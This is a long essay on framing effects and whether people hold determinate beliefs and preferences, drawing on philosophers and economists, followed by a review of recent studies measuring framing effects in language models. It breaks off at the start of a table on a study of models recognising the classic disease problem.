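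Zaller and Feldman conclude that most survey answers don't reflect anything that deserves to be called a true attitude, which seems too strong as a general claim. A defender of true attitudes can say that Ana's attitude is the balance of all her considerations, six to four in favour. She has never added them up, and it is doubtful that she has an opinion on spending as such when the split is so even. But if the split were nine to one, she would give the same answer in two interviews 82% of the time, and it would be odd to deny that she had an opinion. On this theory, people have settled considerations, and their overall verdicts are settled to varying degrees. Zaller later accepted that the fuller model he built on these ideas overlooks some less conventional attitudes that are harder to shape.

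### When the order of thoughts decides the verdict

Ana's answers depend on chance and on averaging, but Gold and List (2004) show in *Framing as Path Dependence* that framing effects require neither. In their model, a person who follows a strict logical rule can still reach opposite conclusions, depending on the order in which they consider propositions.

The person considers a set of propositions, including the target, which is the one they have to decide. For each proposition they have an initial disposition, which is whether they would accept it if they considered it alone. They then take up the propositions one at a time. They accept a proposition if the ones they have already accepted imply it, and accept its negation if those imply the negation, even when this goes against their initial disposition. If neither follows, they go by their initial disposition.

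Gold and List illustrate the conflict they have in mind with someone who would accept P, "if P then Q" and not-Q when considering each alone. Suppose P is "today is Monday" and Q is "the library is closed". If he thinks first about what day it is and then about the library closing on Mondays, he has to conclude that it is closed. But if someone asks him only whether the library is open, he says yes without considering the other two propositions. He has then given opposite verdicts on the same factual proposition, even though he followed the decision rule correctly each time.

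They explain the disease problem in the same way. They assume that a person would accept every line of this table except the last, and has no initial disposition about which programme is better:

| Step | After reading about lives saved | After reading about deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The sure programme certainly saves some people | The sure programme certainly condemns some people to death |
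| 2 | The gamble risks saving nobody | The gamble offers a chance that nobody dies |
| 3 | Saving some people for certain is better than risking saving nobody | A chance that nobody dies is better than condemning some people for certain |
| 4 | So the sure programme is better | So the gamble is better |

Gold and List suggest that a person shows a framing effect if and only if two conditions hold. The logical condition is that one order of thoughts leads the person to accept the target proposition and another leads them to accept its negation. The empirical condition is that two ways of presenting the problem actually lead the person to think in those two orders.

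They prove that the logical condition holds exactly when the person's initial dispositions are implicitly inconsistent about the target, meaning that some propositions the person would accept imply the target and others imply its negation. This inconsistency is easy to miss because the person need not be disposed to accept any proposition together with its negation. Finding it would require working out the consequences of everything the person is disposed to accept.

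The account also covers preference reversals. Given two bets with equal average results, someone may hold both that the one with the better chance of winning is preferable and that the one with the bigger prize is. Being asked to choose brings the first principle to mind, and being asked for a price brings the second. Gold and List can cite some evidence for the empirical condition here, because Schkade and Johnson (1989) found that people who reversed their preferences spent more time looking at payoffs when pricing bets than when choosing between them. For the disease problem, Gold and List offer the two orders as a plausible suggestion and ask for more research.

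Step 3 is the weak point, because each principle implies a verdict only if it holds without exception, and hardly anyone believes that certainly saving one person is better than a 99% chance of saving 600. People more likely believe that a certain rescue counts in a programme's favour, other things being equal, as Lau proposed for Agamemnon's preferences. Such principles can favour different programmes without being inconsistent, and neither implies a verdict. The model then needs a further rule for weighing them, which Zaller and Feldman's averaging supplies.

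Even so, the library and disease cases differ in whether the person has an initial disposition about the target, which matters for determinacy. The man is initially disposed to accept that the library is open. If that is enough for belief, he had a determinate belief, which he abandons when he thinks of the day. Like him, the person facing the epidemic shows a framing effect and has fixed dispositions, but has no initial disposition about the programmes, so there was no preference for the wording to overturn.

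### Beliefs in separate fragments

The man with the library seems to have conflicting beliefs. Some philosophers would say that he keeps these beliefs in separate fragments, each consistent and each guiding him on different occasions. David Lewis described his own case in 1982. He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He didn't notice the conflict because he relied on different parts of this picture at different times.

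Fragments can also explain why people fail to use what they know. Many English speakers can't think of a word ending in "mt", yet say yes at once when asked whether "dreamt" is one. In a chapter of *The Fragmented Mind* (2021), Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo represent a person's state of mind as a table that lists, for each situation in which the person might need information, the information available to them. Such a speaker's table has the answer in the entry for being asked about "dreamt" but not in the entry for being asked to name a word ending in "mt".

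It is natural to say that this speaker believes that "dreamt" ends in "mt" for the purpose of answering yes or no, but not for the purpose of searching for an example. There is a definite fact about each row of the table, but there may be no answer to whether the speaker believes that "dreamt" ends in "mt" when no purpose is specified. Similarly, a patient might have the survival rate available when she thinks about her chances and the death rate available when she thinks about her will. A framing effect would then show that her beliefs vary with the situation, not that she has none.

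If a theorist may add a row to the table for every wording, no pattern of answers could count against the view, just as Maurice could defend any pattern of preferences by dividing his options finely enough. A fragment should therefore explain more than the one answer that led someone to propose it. If the man really has a fragment in which the library is open, then while he is acting on it we should also expect him to set off with his books and tell a friend to meet him there.

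Fragments should also merge when a person brings their contents together. Lewis corrected his map once he noticed the problem, and the man will presumably give up his trip when someone reminds him what day it is. Fragmentation is therefore a good explanation of framing effects that disappear on reflection, but it doesn't explain well why people who reread both versions of the disease problem still wanted to answer each as before. They had all the facts in view at once, so lack of access can't explain why their answers still differed.

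### Beliefs that depend on a topic

Another approach keeps a single body of belief but makes belief depend on what a sentence is about as well as on the situations in which it is true. In standard logics of belief, a person believes a proposition if it is true in every situation compatible with their beliefs. Since "85% of patients survive" and "15% of patients die" are true in the same situations, anyone who believes one also believes the other, so these logics can't represent framing effects on belief.

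In *The Logic of Framing Effects* (2023), Francesco Berto and Aybüke Özgün also require the person to have the sentence's topic in mind. They separate active beliefs, whose topics are in working memory, from passive ones, which the person keeps in long-term memory. A patient who hears that 85% survive actively believes that. If the topic of death isn't in her working memory, she believes only passively that 15% die, even though each sentence is true whenever the other is.

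On this view, the patient passively believes both propositions but actively believes only one. Her belief about the treatment was determinate all along, and the wording affected which part of it she used. Someone who had never learned what "mortality" meant would lack even the passive belief about the mortality rate.

This logic handles missing beliefs well but conflicting ones less well. Suppose a person's beliefs leave open one fixed set of situations, and adding topics only restricts which sentences they actively believe. Then they can believe under one wording that the library is closed and fail to think about it under another, but they can't believe under the second wording that it is open. To represent conflicting beliefs, the logic would have to let the wording change which situations seem possible, which brings back something like fragments. It would also need degrees of belief to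 account for Sarah and the horses.

Topics don't seem to fully explain the disease problem either. In logics of this kind, "not" adds nothing to a sentence's topic, so "people will be saved" and "people will not be saved" are both about saving people. Yet when DeKay used only the language of saving, changing which half of each option he mentioned moved the majority from the sure option to the gamble. Even if 200 people saved and 400 people not saved are different topics because they concern different people, anyone in the experiment who thought about the 200 could easily work out the 400. It isn't clear why having one group in mind should lead to a different choice unless the person also cares about how the outcome sounds.

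## What does it take to have a determinate belief or preference?

Suppose Nora reads full descriptions of the two disease programmes. The first says that under the sure programme 200 people will be saved and 400 will not be saved, and she chooses it over the gamble. An hour later she reads that under the same programme 200 people will not die and 400 will die, and she chooses the gamble. She can see that the descriptions match, and when someone shows her both answers, she still finds each attractive. Did she prefer either programme before she read the first description?

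Whether people have determinate preferences depends on what it is to have a preference, so repeating the experiment wouldn't settle the question. Philosophers have mostly argued about the parallel question for belief. In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about what is inside a person. On the other, which Dennett calls interpretationism, it is more like having style or talent, which we don't expect to find as a separate item inside a person.

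### Interpreting someone who reverses

In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) argues that we can't attribute beliefs one at a time. If someone had no true beliefs about water, cold or solidity, we would have no reason to say they think a piece of ice is melting. An interpreter therefore must start by assuming that a person is mostly consistent and mostly right, and can identify particular mistakes only against that background.

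This leaves room for some inconsistency. Davidson says we have no trouble with "small perturbations against a background with which we are largely in sympathy". How much inconsistency we can make sense of is a matter of degree, and he offers no list of rules that everyone must follow. But the more extreme the irrationality we attribute to someone, the less clear it is what any of their attitudes are.

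Nora is far from that limit. She wants fewer people to die, she understands the odds, and under either wording she would choose a programme that saved 500 people for certain over the gamble. An interpreter can confidently attribute all of this to her, and is unsure only about her preference between the original two programmes.

Davidson describes a tenant who is content with an inconsistent ranking. The tenant can rent a large house for $1,000 a month, a medium one for $800 or a small one for $600. He prefers the large to the medium and the medium to the small, because each time the extra $200 seems worth it. But he prefers the small to the large, because an extra $400 is too much. When Davidson objects that the tenant will always like another house better than the one he picks, the tenant replies that he prefers the small house to the large one only when the medium one isn't available. If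 all three were available, he would take the large one.

Davidson concludes that it was a mistake to try to make the tenant admit he ought to be consistent. He thinks everyone who has preferences already subscribes to the basic principles of decision theory, because an interpreter couldn't identify their preferences otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* quotes his comparison with length. If "longer than" weren't transitive, it would be unclear what we were measuring, and he says the same of "preferred to". The entry adds that a critic could reply that circular preferences are still linked to choice in ways that give "preferred to" some meaning.

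Davidson allows that someone can believe one thing and also believe its opposite, if they never put the two together. So if Nora hadn't compared her answers, an interpreter could say that she preferred each programme to the other and kept these preferences apart. But she has compared them. Davidson holds that an interpreter who finds someone knowingly believing a plain contradiction has misinterpreted them, and knowingly preferring each of two things to the other seems just as hard to make sense of. Davidson should instead say that she sees a reason for each programme, which is consistent, just as someone can consistently have a reason to keep each of two incompatible promises. On this reading, her answers don't show that she prefers either programme overall.

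In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares beliefs to patterns in noisy data. He printed frames of 900 dots in which black and white blocks alternated to form five bars, then corrupted some dots at random. He counts a pattern as real if describing it and listing the exceptions takes less information than listing every dot.

Suppose Nora makes 100 choices between programmes, half described in terms of saving and half in terms of dying. In 80 of them, one programme saves clearly more lives on average, and she always picks it. In the other 20, the averages are equal, and she picks the sure programme 10 times and the gamble 10 times, depending on the wording. The short description "She prefers to save more lives" correctly predicts all 80. "When the averages are equal, she prefers the sure programme" predicts only 10 of the 20, no better than tossing a coin, so adding it doesn't shorten a full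 description of her choices. By Dennett's measure, only the first preference is real. A rule that mentions the wording would predict all 20, but it describes how she responds to words, not which programme she prefers.

Dennett also argues that two different interpretations can fit the same person equally well. In his example, Brown and Jones both predict what a woman called Ella will do. They usually agree, but sometimes they disagree, even about whether she will kill herself. Each is right in some of these cases and dismisses their own mistakes as noise. If neither can find a pattern in the mistakes that would improve their predictions, Dennett thinks no deeper fact could show that only one of them had described Ella's real beliefs. Davidson had compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for measuring the same temperature. Dennett finds the comparison flawed because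 Brown and Jones would place different bets on what Ella will do.

Brown might say that Nora prefers the sure programme but gets rattled by talk of death, while Jones might say that she prefers the gamble but becomes cautious at talk of saving people. Each interpretation would fail in a way that obviously depended on the wording, and once Brown and Jones allowed for this, they would predict exactly the same choices. They would disagree only about which choice was the lapse. The rest of her behaviour might settle that, for instance if she regretted every gamble and never regretted a sure programme. If it didn't, an interpretationist should conclude that it is indeterminate which programme she prefers.

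Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, adds that people attribute beliefs by many different standards, and argues that what someone believes can therefore be indeterminate between interpreters. If the same is true of preferences, an official who needs a decision from Nora and a friend who wants to understand her could describe her preferences differently without either being wrong.

### Matching part of a pattern

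A dispositionalist holds that to have a belief is to be disposed to act, feel and think in the ways typical of it. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, calls the typical set of dispositions a stereotype. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, look there when she wants a beer, offer one to a thirsty guest and feel surprised if the beer is gone. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. The more of these dispositions she has, and the more central they are to the stereotype, the more accurate it is to say she has the belief.

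Many people match only part of a stereotype. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to a friend over lunch, but she is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would admit it to her therapist. She is quite sure of one thing in some situations and quite sure of the opposite in others, so it would be misleading to call her about 60% confident. Schwitzgebel holds that she is in between believing and not believing it. Once we know how she would act, feel and think in each situation, there is nothing more to learn about what she really believes.

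Schwitzgebel says much the same about someone who greatly enjoys ice cream on some occasions and detests it on others, for no apparent reason. There may be no answer to whether she really likes it. Nora is in a similar position. After reading about people being saved, she would choose the sure programme, recommend it to others and be relieved if the government adopted it. After reading about people dying, she would respond the same way to the gamble.

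A dispositionalist might say that Nora prefers the sure programme and that the second wording merely stops her from showing it. Schwitzgebel allows such excuses. Joe may believe that there is beer in his fridge but keep quiet because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel doubts that any general rule separates good excuses from bad ones, but suggests considering how wide a range of circumstances the exception covers and how much they matter. The bomb affects Joe only while it is there, but news reports on epidemics mention deaths all the time, so a preference that disappeared whenever anyone mentioned deaths would be absent on many of the occasions when Nora could use it.

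### A stored answer

*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore, 2023) explains that Schwitzgebel calls his own account superficial and contrasts it with deep accounts, which identify a belief with whatever inside a person causes the pattern. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a deep account. According to Dennett, Fodor thought that beliefs are formulas written in the brain in a language of thought, and that the pattern exists there in a pure form but shows imperfectly in behaviour because people make slips. On such a view, Nora may have a stored preference for one programme, and she may have failed to retrieve it when she gave one of her answers.

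Retrieval can fail. Schwitzgebel describes gradually forgetting an old telephone number until he could recall it only with a prompt. But different prompts, if they work, should bring back the same number. Nora reaches different answers under the two wordings and finds each attractive. When she sees both answers, she doesn't recognise either as what she had thought all along. We might expect her to if one wording had blocked the stored answer and she had made up another.

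A defender of stored states would do better to say that Nora had stored only general attitudes, such as a wish to prevent deaths, and worked out her answer from those. This leaves open whether those attitudes allow only one answer, and the weak and middle claims about constructed preferences differ on that question.

Fodor's view would explain why people's answers are so definite, but Dennett replies that a definite answer needn't come from a definite state. He made a second set of frames by scattering black dots around five centres, so that the dark areas faded into the light ones. He then placed a small window on the frame at random, gave every dot inside it the colour of the majority, and repeated this many times. This produced bars with sharp edges, although the original scattering had produced none.

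Dennett and the philosopher Paul Churchland think putting thoughts into words has a similar effect, because words are discrete and the underlying states aren't. The disease questionnaire adds to the effect by allowing only two answers.

### What economists mean by a preference

Economists have a similar dispute. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe behaviourism as the view that preferences are just a way of redescribing what people do. Behaviourism remains influential through revealed preference theory, in which economists derive people's preferences from their choices. Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that preferences, like electrons, are real even though nobody can observe them directly.

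For a behaviourist, Nora can't have a hidden preference that her choices fail to reflect. The only ranking of the two programmes that fits both of her choices is a tie. Thoma (2020) notes that such cases are a challenge for economists who measure people's welfare by their preferences. A behaviourist could count each programme under each description as a separate option, much as Broome's Maurice did with staying at home, but we could then no longer infer from Nora's choices how she ranks the programmes themselves.

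A mentalist can treat Nora's choices as evidence of a hidden preference that something sometimes interferes with. But the mentalist should be able to point to something this preference explains besides the one choice that agrees with it, just as physicists accept electrons because electrons explain many different observations.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines preferences as judgments: a person prefers one thing to another if she ranks it higher after considering everything she thinks is relevant to their value (discussed in Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016, *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*). If she must have actually done this thinking, Nora had no preference before the experiment, and few people who answer surveys about unfamiliar policies have one either. If she only needs to be someone who would rank one programme higher after thinking it through, Nora may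 have had a preference all along. But she would then have to reach the same ranking whichever description she started from, since she doesn't think the wording is relevant to the programmes' value. Hausman accepts that sound reasoning may leave some pairs unranked.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

Many economists who study framing assume that people have consistent underlying preferences that their mistakes obscure. Sunstein and Thaler, for example, call a decision bad if the person wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. These economists explain the errors psychologically but don't explain how the agent inside arrives at a complete and consistent ranking.

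To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. He knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts showed that the fruit was better, he would realise it and have the self-control to take it. But the facts may not determine which is better, and he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front of the counter. Infante and colleagues see no principle of reasoning that he would break by taking it. So removing all of Joe's limitations might not reveal a preference that the display had been hiding.

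People who reflect carefully may reach an answer, but it needn't be one they had before. The statistician Leonard Savage found that his choices violated his theory of rational choice. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000.

Savage then rewrote all four options as lotteries with 100 numbered tickets. In each pair, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he chose, so he ignored them. Both choices came down to whether he would swap a certain $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He wouldn't, so he reversed his second preference and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues don't object to his doing this, but they see no reason to think that these particular reflections led to the only correct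 answer.

Hausman replied that preferences can be mistaken even if there is no inner agent. A woman might care about her health, know that sugar binges are bad for it and regret each one. From these other attitudes we can tell that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational. We are asking what would make her attitudes fit together, and needn't suppose that part of her mind has already worked it out. In their rejoinder, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledged that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they were criticising.

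Hausman's reply is convincing for the woman with the sugar binges because her other attitudes all favour the same preference, but Nora's other attitudes don't. The Stanford entry distinguishes gaps in a ranking that can be filled in only one way from gaps that can be filled in several. Nora could become consistent by always taking the sure programme or by always taking the gamble, and either policy would fit her concern for saving lives. We therefore can't infer which policy she already preferred from the requirement that she be consistent.

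Infante and colleagues accept that in some cases people's true preferences are fairly clear. Some energy suppliers sell the same product under different and complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to find the cheapest. We can reasonably assume that these customers would rather pay less and have made a mistake. But in one experiment, students valued a coffee mug at $3.12 if they were choosing between the mug and money, and at $7.12 if they already owned it. There was no comparable standard for deciding which of these prices was wrong.

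### Must a settled attitude survive every rewording?

The argument against determinate attitudes assumed that someone with a determinate preference will choose the same option under any two equivalent descriptions. A strict behaviourist can accept this, but it is too strong on the other accounts. Davidson's interpreter expects occasional lapses, Schwitzgebel allows excuses, and Fodor's stored states can fail to control what a person does. On Hausman's definition, people may choose before they have thought the matter through.

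A better premise is that someone with a determinate preference will choose the same option under equivalent descriptions unless something interferes. This would be trivially true if any wording that changed the answer counted as interference, so we need independent evidence that the person had the preference all along. The plain version of the marble lotteries provided such evidence. A tired respondent who disowns an answer the next morning might also provide it.

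Dennett notes that we can also refute an interpretation by showing that defending it takes more and more fanciful stories. In his example, someone defends the claim that a woman didn't believe a gun was loaded by saying that she took the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates. If we had to invent a new distraction to explain each time Nora chose the gamble, we would have a similar reason to stop saying that she prefers the sure programme.

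Nora understood both descriptions, saw that they matched and didn't withdraw either answer. Unless something else in her behaviour favours one programme, we should conclude that she had no determinate preference between them. Many people who reverse their choices in experiments may differ from Nora, because they misread a number or would quickly withdraw one of their answers.

### Settled on slavery, unsettled on vaccines

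Nora may still have determinate attitudes about other things. Suppose we ask her whether the law should permit slavery, or whether it should prohibit it. She opposes slavery under both wordings, and would under any other wording she understood. Her answers alone don't prove that her attitude is settled. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* discusses people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but are disposed to act as though they weren't. But if Nora also refuses to buy goods made by slaves and gets angry when anyone defends slavery, she has a determinate attitude on any of these accounts.

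Now suppose that both options in the disease problem are vaccine programmes, and that we vary how many people the sure one saves. Nora might choose as follows:

| Lives the sure programme saves | Described as people saved | Described as people dying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 150 | Gamble | Gamble |
| 150 to 260 | Sure programme | Gamble |
| More than 260 | Sure programme | Sure programme |

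The wording affects Nora's choice only when the sure programme saves between 150 and 260 people, and the width of that range is a rough measure of how unsettled she is. A colleague's choices might depend on the wording only between 195 and 205. In the original problem, where the sure programme saves exactly 200, both would change their choice when the wording changed, and the experimenter could not tell that the colleague is much more settled.

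On Schwitzgebel's account, it is natural to say that Nora partly prefers the sure programme, which saves 200 people, because she has some of the dispositions typical of that preference and lacks others. An interpretationist can also say this, since one description of a person may fit better than another without fitting perfectly. A behaviourist can say only that a given ranking fits some of her choices.

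Under Hausman's stricter definition, once Nora has thought everything through, she either ranks the sure programme above the gamble or doesn't, although she may do so for some numbers and not for others. Schwitzgebel objects to theories of stored states because a representation seems to be either fully present or absent, whereas people can be in between believing something and not believing it. A defender of these theories can answer that Geraldine has stored two conflicting beliefs and that her situation determines which one guides her. The defender could also say that Nora's stored attitudes settle her choice when the sure programme saves 300 people but not when it saves 200.

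## Do language models show framing effects?

When psychologists give one person both versions of a framing problem, the person may remember their first answer. Experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, avoid this problem. A language model learns from vast amounts of text to write a fitting continuation of whatever a user types. Researchers can ask the same model a question in hundreds of separate conversations, with nothing carried over between them, and count how often it gives each answer under each wording.

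Testing language models for framing effects poses two difficulties specific to models. Their answers can change between runs or after a trivial rewording, so a difference between two versions of a question may have nothing to do with gains and losses. Models are also trained on text that describes the famous experiments and their results, which may influence their answers.

### Sure options and gambles

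Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested six models on close variants of the disease problem. The models made 11,519 choices about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each scenario the sure option kept a third of what was at risk, such as 200 of 600 people, and the gamble kept everything or nothing. One version described the sure option by what it would save, and the other by what it would lose. In some runs the model could first read up to two, three or four of seven information cards, on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case.

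| Model | Sure option, gains, no cards | Sure option, losses, no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
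| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

The gaps are in percentage points, rounded after subtraction. Without cards, all six models chose the gamble more often when the wording changed from gains to losses, as people do. Five of the six gaps are larger than the 29 points the Many Labs teams found among people, though the scenarios differ. The percentages pool four scenarios, so GPT-4.1's 38% could mean that it was undecided in each or that it always gambled in some and never in others.

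In every model, the gap was smaller with two cards than with none. It then grew again in two models, and GPT-4o-mini ended with a larger gap than it had without cards. Before most of the runs, Chandramouli and Gernand decided to treat a gap as negligible only if they could be confident it was under 10 points. Only 2 of the 18 gaps with cards met that standard.

The gap between wordings may have shrunk because better-informed models pay less attention to wording, but the experiment can't separate that explanation from three others. First, most of the cards counted against the gamble, which came later, had more side effects or did wider damage if it failed, and the models nearly always opened the worst-case card. A model that reads mainly about the gamble's drawbacks has a reason to take the sure option under either wording, so the gap will shrink even if the wording matters as much as before.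 Second, the cards described outcomes both as kept and as lost, much as DeKay did when he gave people both options in full. Third, the models answered in one step without cards and in two steps with them.

### Advice about a single plan

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested advice instead of gambles. It used 240 scenarios about health, money, education or careers, and legal disputes. In one, a user is thinking of investing $8,000 of $20,000 in savings in a friend's startup. The user says either that the investment has a 60% chance of leading to a positive financial outcome or that it has a 40% chance of not doing so, and asks what to do. Each scenario had four levels of probability and three wordings (positive, negative and neutral), which made 2,880 prompts. The model had to recommend yes, no or uncertain. This is closer to attribute framing than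 to risky-choice framing by the definitions used so far, because the wording describes one plan by its chance of success or of failure.

| Model | Advice changed with the wording | Changed between yes and no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
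| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| All seven | 32.4% | 0.63% |

Almost all the changes (98.1%) were to or from "uncertain". The most common was from "uncertain" when the user mentioned success to "no" when the user mentioned failure, followed by a change from "yes" to "uncertain". Mentioning failure therefore made the advice more cautious but hardly ever reversed a recommendation, so a test that counted only reversals between "yes" and "no" would have missed almost all the changes.

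It's less clear that the changes are mistakes. The prompts include little about what the user stands to lose or how much risk they can bear, so "uncertain" and "no" may both be defensible. The two wordings also may not give the same information. A man who tells his adviser that there is a 40% chance his plan won't work has chosen to mention failure, perhaps because he has doubts, and a good human adviser might take that into account. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether their models were responding to what the wording suggested about the user. Their result shows that the advice depends on the wording, which matters to anyone who relies on it, but it is weaker evidence of inconsistency than a changed choice between two fully described programmes would be.

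### How much is noise?

Zhang and colleagues set temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. This should make answers nearly repeatable, but some variation remained. To measure it, they rewrote 32 of their scenarios in a conversational style and gave each version to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times. Two answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, while an answer to the success wording disagreed with an answer to the failure wording 34.3% of the time. If the wording made no difference, both figures would be about 7%, so random variation between runs doesn't explain most of the disagreement between wordings.

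The figures for individual models are less stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its advice in 32.6% of the original comparisons but in only 14.1% of the conversational ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 22.8% to 32.0%. The conversational test used far fewer scenarios, but it would still be unwise to rank models by their susceptibility to framing based on one set of sentences.

Repeating the same text also sets a low bar, because models may change their answers after any rewording, including one that has nothing to do with gains and losses. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, compared their framed versions with plain paraphrases. They gave three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) dilemmas from ethics, medicine, law and personal relationships, and reworded them in three ways:

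| Change in wording | Decisions that flipped | Flipped after a plain paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stresses a particular value | 36–47% | 18–22% |
| Stresses short-term or long-term consequences | 23–38% | 16–23% |
| Describes an option more vividly | 9–17% | 11–19% |

The ranges run from the least to the most changeable of the three models. In their headline result, framing flipped 28.6% of decisions, but paraphrases alone flipped about 18%. Vivid language flipped no more decisions than a paraphrase did, and a study without this comparison could easily have reported it as a framing effect. The other two kinds of rewording did influence decisions, but they are emphasis framing. In one example, the framed versions describe a social media post with a harmful ideology as "a post unsafe for people" or as "a contested idea raising an open debate". These descriptions bring in different considerations,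 as the two news stories about the Klan rally did.

Paraphrasing mattered in the experiment with the cards too. The no-card gap varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model, across the original text and two paraphrases that kept every number and the gain or loss wording. When Chandramouli and Gernand pooled all their versions, the gap was still at least 30 points in each model. The direction of the effect therefore seems secure for these six models, but its size seems much less certain.

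### Does reasoning remove the effect?

Some newer models, known as reasoning models, work through a problem in writing before they answer, so we might expect them to notice when two descriptions are equivalent. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. They concluded that reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are insensitive to gain and loss framing, while conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are highly sensitive to it.

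Ge and colleagues' experiment doesn't test equivalence framing, however. It used three pairs of options, one of which was an 80% chance of 5,000 versus a certain 3,500, and created the loss version by putting the word "lose" in front of the same numbers. Gaining 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, so it isn't inconsistent to treat them differently.

The scoring confirms this. For each pair, let *g* be the share of runs in which a model picks a given option when the numbers are gains, and *l* the share in which it picks that option when they are losses. The study's measure of consistency is

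1 − average of |*g* − (1 − *l*)|

A model gets a perfect score if it takes as a gain exactly what it refuses as a loss. This scoring is right for someone who goes by averages. The gamble is worth 4,000 on average, so they should take it over the sure 3,500 when they stand to win and avoid it when they stand to lose. But someone who always prefers certainty and takes the sure 3,500 both times scores zero on this pair without contradicting themselves. Someone who takes the sure gain and then gambles to avoid the sure loss gets a perfect score, although prospect theory uses this pattern to explain the reversal in the disease problem. Ge and colleagues were surprised that their 360 human participants seemed less affected by framing than the conversational models, but the scoring may partly explain this.

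A loss version of a question can keep the same outcomes if it also changes the starting point, as Tversky and Kahneman did when they told people to imagine being $300 or $500 richer. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used questions of this kind to study older models. Claude 2 answered one of six preference questions as most people do, and the later and larger Claude 3 Opus answered four that way. On ten belief questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right. Not all these questions concern framing, but the results suggest that a model can get better at probability without becoming less like people in its choices between gambles.

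Ge and colleagues show that the leading reasoning models choose much as a person would who cared only about average payoffs. But wording can sway such a person in the disease problem, where both options have the same average, or when a user asks for advice without saying what is at stake. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the consistent models in Ge and colleagues' study, but it and GPT-5 each changed their advice in nearly a third of Zhang and colleagues' original comparisons. Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models, and they turned off step-by-step thinking in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

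There is less evidence on newer models. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM 5.2, Qwen 3.7 Plus and seven smaller models. Each model chose between a standard and a premium version of a product, such as a jar of jam, after reading a remark that suggested either a treat or a routine purchase. For instance, the shopper had recently earned a small reward or had no special reason to buy. All twelve models picked the premium product more often after a remark that suggested a treat, on average more than twice as often. Sun and colleagues also switched step-by-step reasoning on and off in four Qwen 3 models, and found that it didn't reliably reduce the effect and sometimes increased it.

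A sensible shopper might also spend more after earning a reward, so these models didn't violate description invariance. The results show that recent models are sensitive to context, but not that they answer equivalent descriptions differently. On that second question, the newest general-purpose model in these studies is Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the studies covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

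### Models that have read about the experiment

The disease problem probably appears many times in a language model's training text, whereas few of Tversky and Kahneman's students can have known what it was testing. Models also seem to have been trained on psychological questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that 21 models could accurately recall items from four widely used questionnaires, score responses to them, and adjust their own answers to reach a target score.

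Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested how such familiarity affects framing. He gave gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, either the textbook disease problem or an invented story with the same structure about a logistics failure. He named the psychological effect under study in the instructions for half the conditions and presented the problem as a routine task in the other half. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the model chose the sure option under gain wording than under loss wording.

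| Scenario | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
| --- | --- | --- |
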